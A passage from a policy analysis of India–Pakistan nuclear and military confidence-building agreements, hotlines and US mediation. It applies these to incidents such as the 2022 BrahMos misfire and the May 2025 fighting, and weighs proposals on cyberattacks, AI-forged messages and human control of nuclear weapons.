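| 1988, nuclear installations | Neither side attacks the other's nuclear installations, and each sends the other a list of them every 1 January | Airbases, missile bases and command posts |
| 1991, airspace | Combat aircraft stay 10 km away from the other side's airspace, and each air force investigates and reports accidental violations | Missiles |
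| 1991, exercises | Advance notice of large exercises and troop movements | Small units, such as a few missile launchers leaving a garrison |
| 2005, missile tests | Advance notice of ballistic-missile tests from land or sea | Cruise missiles, air-defence missiles and accidental launches |
| 2007, nuclear accidents | Immediate notice of an accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war | Accidents with conventional weapons |

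### Which agreements are still in use

After the Pahalgam killings in April 2025, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and each country expelled the other's military attachés. Pakistan claimed the right to suspend every agreement with India, but it is not known to have suspended any of the five in the table.

The 1988 agreement is working best. Repussard and colleagues counted 34 consecutive exchanges of lists by January 2025, and the governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting. They even exchanged them in January 2002, when India had mobilised nearly 800,000 troops after an attack on its parliament.

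Under the 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan are to give each other at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which a ballistic missile test may take place, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Agreement on Pre-notification of the ‘Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles’*, a guide for Indian civil-service candidates. The standard form, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005), gives the dates and confirms that the launch site, flight path and impact area follow the agreement's rules. Vajiram & Ravi reports that Pakistan urged India to keep to the timetable after India's 2024 test of an Agni-V with several warheads, so Pakistan still regarded the agreement as binding. The governments rarely publish notices given under this agreement or the two agreements of 1991, so outsiders cannot tell how well either side kept to the rules in 2026.

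The 2007 agreement may have lapsed. It runs for five years at a time, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a renewal until 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). That term ended in February 2022, about two weeks before India fired the BrahMos into Pakistan. No later renewal appears to be public, although the governments may have agreed on one without announcing it.

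### How the agreements would have worked in the real incidents

| Incident | Closest agreement | Did it apply? | Could it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter at Srinagar, 2019 | None | No, because India shot down its own aircraft | No |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | 2007, nuclear accidents | Probably not, because the missile was apparently conventional | Yes, if it had covered any stray missile |
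| Drone attacks, May 2025 | 1991, airspace | Doubtful, because it does not mention drones | Very little, because Pakistan denied sending any |
| Strike on Nur Khan, May 2025 | 1988, nuclear installations | No, because it does not cover airbases | Only if it had covered sites close to the nuclear headquarters |
| Reported hit on the Kirana Hills, May 2025 | 1988, nuclear installations | Only if Pakistan had listed a site there | Not by itself, because it bans only deliberate attacks |
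| Rumour of a radiation leak, May 2025 | 2007, nuclear accidents | Only to a real leak | Slightly |

The 2007 agreement is the closest fit for the BrahMos accident, but it is limited to nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to use for a missile whose warhead is in doubt. Under the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, each side must immediately report any accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could lead to nuclear war. India says the BrahMos is a conventional missile, so if it had reported the launch under this agreement, Pakistan might have concluded that the missile was nuclear.

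In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, the two governments undertook to report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war, whatever kind of weapon was involved. The 2007 agreement used narrower wording. *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a joint study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, describes the agreement as motivated by the fear that one side might mistake the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon for a deliberate attack by the other.

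The 1988 agreement bans actions "aimed at" damaging a nuclear installation. If General Chauhan is right that an Indian drone hit the Kirana Hills by mistake, India did not break the agreement, even if a site there was on Pakistan's secret list of installations. McClafferty reports that some of the people she interviewed credit the agreement with preventing strikes on nuclear sites in 2025. They may be right, but India also had other strong reasons not to bomb a reactor or a store of nuclear material in a neighbouring country.

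During the Mumbai crisis of December 2008, Pakistan said that Indian jets had flown 2 to 4 kilometres into its airspace on two consecutive days. According to Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Pakistan publicly accepted India's explanation that the pilots had strayed, but warned that its air force was ready. They do not say whether the 1991 airspace agreement played any part. India's explanation was enough to contain an apparent accident in the middle of a crisis, though it probably helped that the jets had dropped nothing.

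### The line between the armies

The Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) can speak directly at any time, and no treaty limits what they discuss. Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reported that the governments had decided in 2005 to upgrade the DGMOs' line and set up another between their foreign secretaries. In February 2021 the DGMOs jointly recommitted their armies to the ceasefire along the Line of Control.

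The hotline has often gone unused when it was needed. Yusuf and Zeb say that it did not operate during the ten-month standoff of 2001–02, and India did not use it after the BrahMos launch. McClafferty notes that in some crises each side feared the other would use the hotline to deceive it.

On 7 May 2025 India used the line to explain its first strikes and say that it planned no more. India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that Pakistan had brusquely rejected the message and promised a severe response. The equipment worked and India got its message across, but Pakistan still wanted to retaliate. A telephone line can correct a mistaken belief about what India is doing, but Pakistan's wish to retaliate did not depend on such a belief.

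On 10 May Pakistan's DGMO waited four hours to speak to Ghai. India said at the time that Ghai was in meetings, but in Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026), Chauhan says that India had planned further waves of strikes and wanted to achieve its military objectives before considering a ceasefire. If so, India treated the call as the opening of a negotiation, in which making the other side wait can be an advantage. The same delay would have been dangerous if Pakistan had been calling about a stray missile. Staff in New Delhi could perhaps have taken an urgent message, but a caller should not have to depend on that.

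Chauhan also says Pakistan wanted to stop because it believed its strikes had achieved their aim. If he is right, and if the strikes did as little damage as the Stimson Center's evidence suggests, a false belief helped end the fighting, and correcting it that morning might have prolonged the war.

McClafferty argues that the continued use of the line in May 2025 shows it kept some credibility, despite the apparent silence on 8 and 9 May. More importantly, many of her interviewees pointed out that the DGMOs can settle the terms of a ceasefire only after political leaders have decided to have one.

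Reporting an accident might in practice require a political decision, though it should not. The directors general of military operations (DGMOs) are army officers, but the Indian Air Force fired the BrahMos missile. The air force would have had to admit the accident to the army, and the army would then have needed permission to admit it to Pakistan.

### Notice of cruise-missile tests and accidental launches

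The 2005 agreement covers only "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missiles", according to the text in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012). Five days after negotiators settled the terms in August 2005, Pakistan carried out the first test of its Babur cruise missile, which the agreement did not cover, and did not tell India. On the day of the signing in October, India tested two air-defence missiles, which Dawn noted were also outside the agreement.

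At BASIC's meetings, Indian and Pakistani specialists proposed extending the two countries' agreement on advance notice of missile tests to advanced weapons such as hypersonic cruise missiles. The governments could use the existing notification form with one line changed. They would probably object on grounds of secrecy, since notice tells the other side when to switch on its radars and listening equipment. India would also be telling Pakistan about missiles that India says it needs against China. Verifying tests of high-flying missiles would be fairly easy, because radar can show whether they took place as announced, but it could miss a low-flying missile.

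Advance notice of missile tests would not have prevented the confusion of March 2022, because nobody had planned a launch. It could even make a similar accident more frightening, since if both countries always announced their tests, an unannounced missile could only be a mistake or an attack.

Notice of accidental launches is therefore more urgent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. India and Pakistan could return to the broad wording of the Lahore memorandum and apply it explicitly to conventional missiles. Writing for CISS, the Pakistani analyst Saima Sial cites the BrahMos accident in arguing for stronger communication channels, but does not specify who should call whom.

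A useful rule would let a duty officer call the other side about an accidental launch before anyone knew its cause. The objections are that the call would admit fault and that an attacker could make the same call to delay a response. To be believed, the caller would have to give details that the other side could check, such as the number of missiles, their type and their programmed route. Pakistani officers could have compared the route with their radar track within minutes. They could have confirmed that there was no warhead only by examining the wreckage, but an hour without a second missile would also have supported the caller's account.

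### Cyberattacks and forged messages

Repussard and colleagues also report a proposal to extend the 1988 agreement to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Each country would promise not to attack the other's systems, and to report suspected intrusions to the other and consult it before responding. Some participants wanted the agreement to cover important data centres and the satellites that support nuclear forces as well.

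The 1988 agreement may already cover some cyberattacks, because it bans action aimed at damaging a nuclear installation without specifying the type of weapon. Sabotaging a listed reactor with malware would arguably violate it, but spying on a reactor's office computers, as in the Kudankulam case, would not.

Participants doubted that the governments could agree on an extension soon, or would rely on one in a severe crisis. Verification is the main difficulty. India can watch for an air raid on its reactors, but no inspector could show that Pakistan had left nothing hidden in an Indian network, or that India had left nothing hidden in a Pakistani one. The victim might not find an intrusion for months and might then blame the wrong country. Each government sends the other a list of its reactors, but neither would want to send a list of its nuclear command networks, because it would help an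 attacker. A general promise without a list seems more realistic. It would let a country that found an intruder ask for an explanation under an agreed procedure, though that country would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Wan thinks states are unlikely to accept restraints on newer weapons, because nuclear-armed countries want an advantage and others want to catch up. A duty to report and consult might be easier to accept than a ban, because no state would have to give up a weapon.

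For fabricated video and audio, participants suggested a government working group on AI and misinformation, and a separate "cyber-nuclear hotline" for clarifying threats as they arise. If a video showed a Pakistani general announcing an attack, an Indian officer could call and ask whether it was real. But a Pakistani government planning an attack would also say the video was fake, so the hotline would work better for claims that can be checked in other ways, such as a reported blackout.

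It would also need protection against forgery. On 28 November 2008, during the Mumbai attacks, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, who threatened an imminent attack. Yusuf and Zeb identify the caller as an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra precautions, and hours passed before the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax. Sial warns that AI-cloned voices could make such calls much harder to detect. Hanging up and calling back on a number that both governments had agreed on beforehand would still help.

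### Human control over nuclear weapons

The specialists at BASIC's Istanbul meeting strongly agreed that humans should always remain in the nuclear decision chain. They suggested that India and Pakistan promise this separately or in a joint statement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States and China had made a similar statement in November 2024. Some participants thought neither India nor Pakistan would commit before the five permanent members did.

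A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions is easy to make, partly because its meaning is vague. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on human control but have not said which steps it covers. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends is technically in control. Neither India nor Pakistan could inspect the software in the other's command posts to check that the promise was being kept.

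Pakistan's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles gives India better reassurance than a promise about software would, because satellites might detect warheads being fitted to missiles. Pakistan has less of this reassurance about any Indian warheads already at sea.

In international forums, Pakistan has been more willing than India to support rules on military AI. In December 2023 India was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which Pakistan supported. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, Pakistan endorsed the final document, which called for human control over nuclear use, and India did not. Neither country joined an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023. A separate General Assembly resolution addressed AI in nuclear command in 2025. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, however,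 and a country's vote is not evidence of what software it uses.

India is ahead of Pakistan in most military technology, so it has more to lose from limits and Pakistan has more to gain. India's votes do not mean that it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

### Somewhere to discuss all this

Since official talks have stopped, Repussard and colleagues propose a joint working group of technical experts and policymakers that would meet unofficially. Their model is the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s to sort out questions about their arms agreements. Pakistani members could, for example, ask what an Indian interceptor is for before a crisis made the question urgent. The group could not inspect anything, and its members might not know their own country's secrets. It would need some official support to have any influence.

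*What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) reported in June that an unofficial channel between the two countries had quietly reopened. Two months later, Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) described New Delhi as narrowing the scope for talks. A working group on technology might survive despite this, because it could avoid Kashmir. For now, though, giving duty officers the right to report a stray missile looks more achievable than the larger schemes.

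### Washington as the usual go-between

In past crises, the United States has done most of what these agreements were meant to do. Yusuf and Zeb trace its role through five crises since 2001. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, and he and Zeb present Pakistan's conduct favourably, but much of the diplomatic record they describe is undisputed.

In 2001–02 the governments communicated only in public or through other countries. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, assured Pakistan that India would not attack. In 2019 Imran Khan tried to telephone Modi, but India refused the call and suggested he send any urgent message through its high commissioner in Islamabad. American officials then persuaded each side that the other was not preparing nuclear weapons. In 2025 Marco Rubio told each government that the other was ready to stop.

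American officials can use their own satellites and intelligence to tell Pakistan whether an Indian statement seems true, which a hotline cannot do. Each government may believe them when it would not believe the other. They are usually too slow to help with a missile already in flight. Checking a threatening phone call or a report of moving warheads can take hours, which was fast enough in 2008.

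A go-between can also spread alarm. After the Mumbai attacks, Senator John McCain visited the region and gave Pakistani leaders the impression that India meant to strike and that Washington could not stop it. It was unclear whether he spoke for his government. Pakistan used Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, to send India a threat of immediate retaliation. Yet according to Yusuf and Zeb, India had made it clear to the United States that it was not planning military action.

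### Does mediation encourage risk?

Yusuf and Zeb argue that American tolerance has emboldened India. In 2016 Washington hinted that India had a right to strike across the Line of Control. In 2019 it supported India's right to defend itself and, after India bombed Balakot, urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Three days after the Pahalgam killings in 2025, Trump said the two countries would work things out themselves. On this view, India could expect Washington to hold Pakistan back after an Indian strike.

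Pakistan has this incentive too. Yusuf and Zeb say that in 2001–02 it tried to keep Washington worried about nuclear war so that Washington would restrain India. A government that does this has a reason to look more dangerous than it is, and so to send a false signal on purpose. Pakistan may have done so on 10 May 2025, when it announced and then denied a meeting of its National Command Authority.

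The record only partly supports the argument. India did not tell Washington before its 2016 strikes, and Pakistan did not tell it before retaliating in 2019. Both seem to have feared that the Americans would try to stop them, and a government counting on American help would not behave this way. If leaders had been relying on a rescue, Vance's refusal on 8 May 2025 to get involved should have made them more cautious, but the fighting grew over the next two days, though they may not have believed him. India's elections and anger over the killings also explain its strikes at least as well as American tolerance does.

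A milder and more persuasive argument is that mediation, even if it does not cause the strikes, lets both governments neglect their own channels, because someone else has always carried the message in the end. McClafferty likewise warns that American help has been uneven and cannot replace regular arrangements between the two countries.

American help may also be harder to get next time. India rejects outside mediation in public and dislikes Trump's repeated claims that he arranged the ceasefire. In Hindustan Times' *It didn’t leak from us* (2026), Chauhan hints that Pakistan passed the details to the Americans. An Indian government that expects Washington to take the credit may be slower to involve it. China could hardly replace the United States, since India sees China as Pakistan's partner. If India had to explain another stray missile, Pakistan might have no outsider it trusted to confirm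 the explanation.
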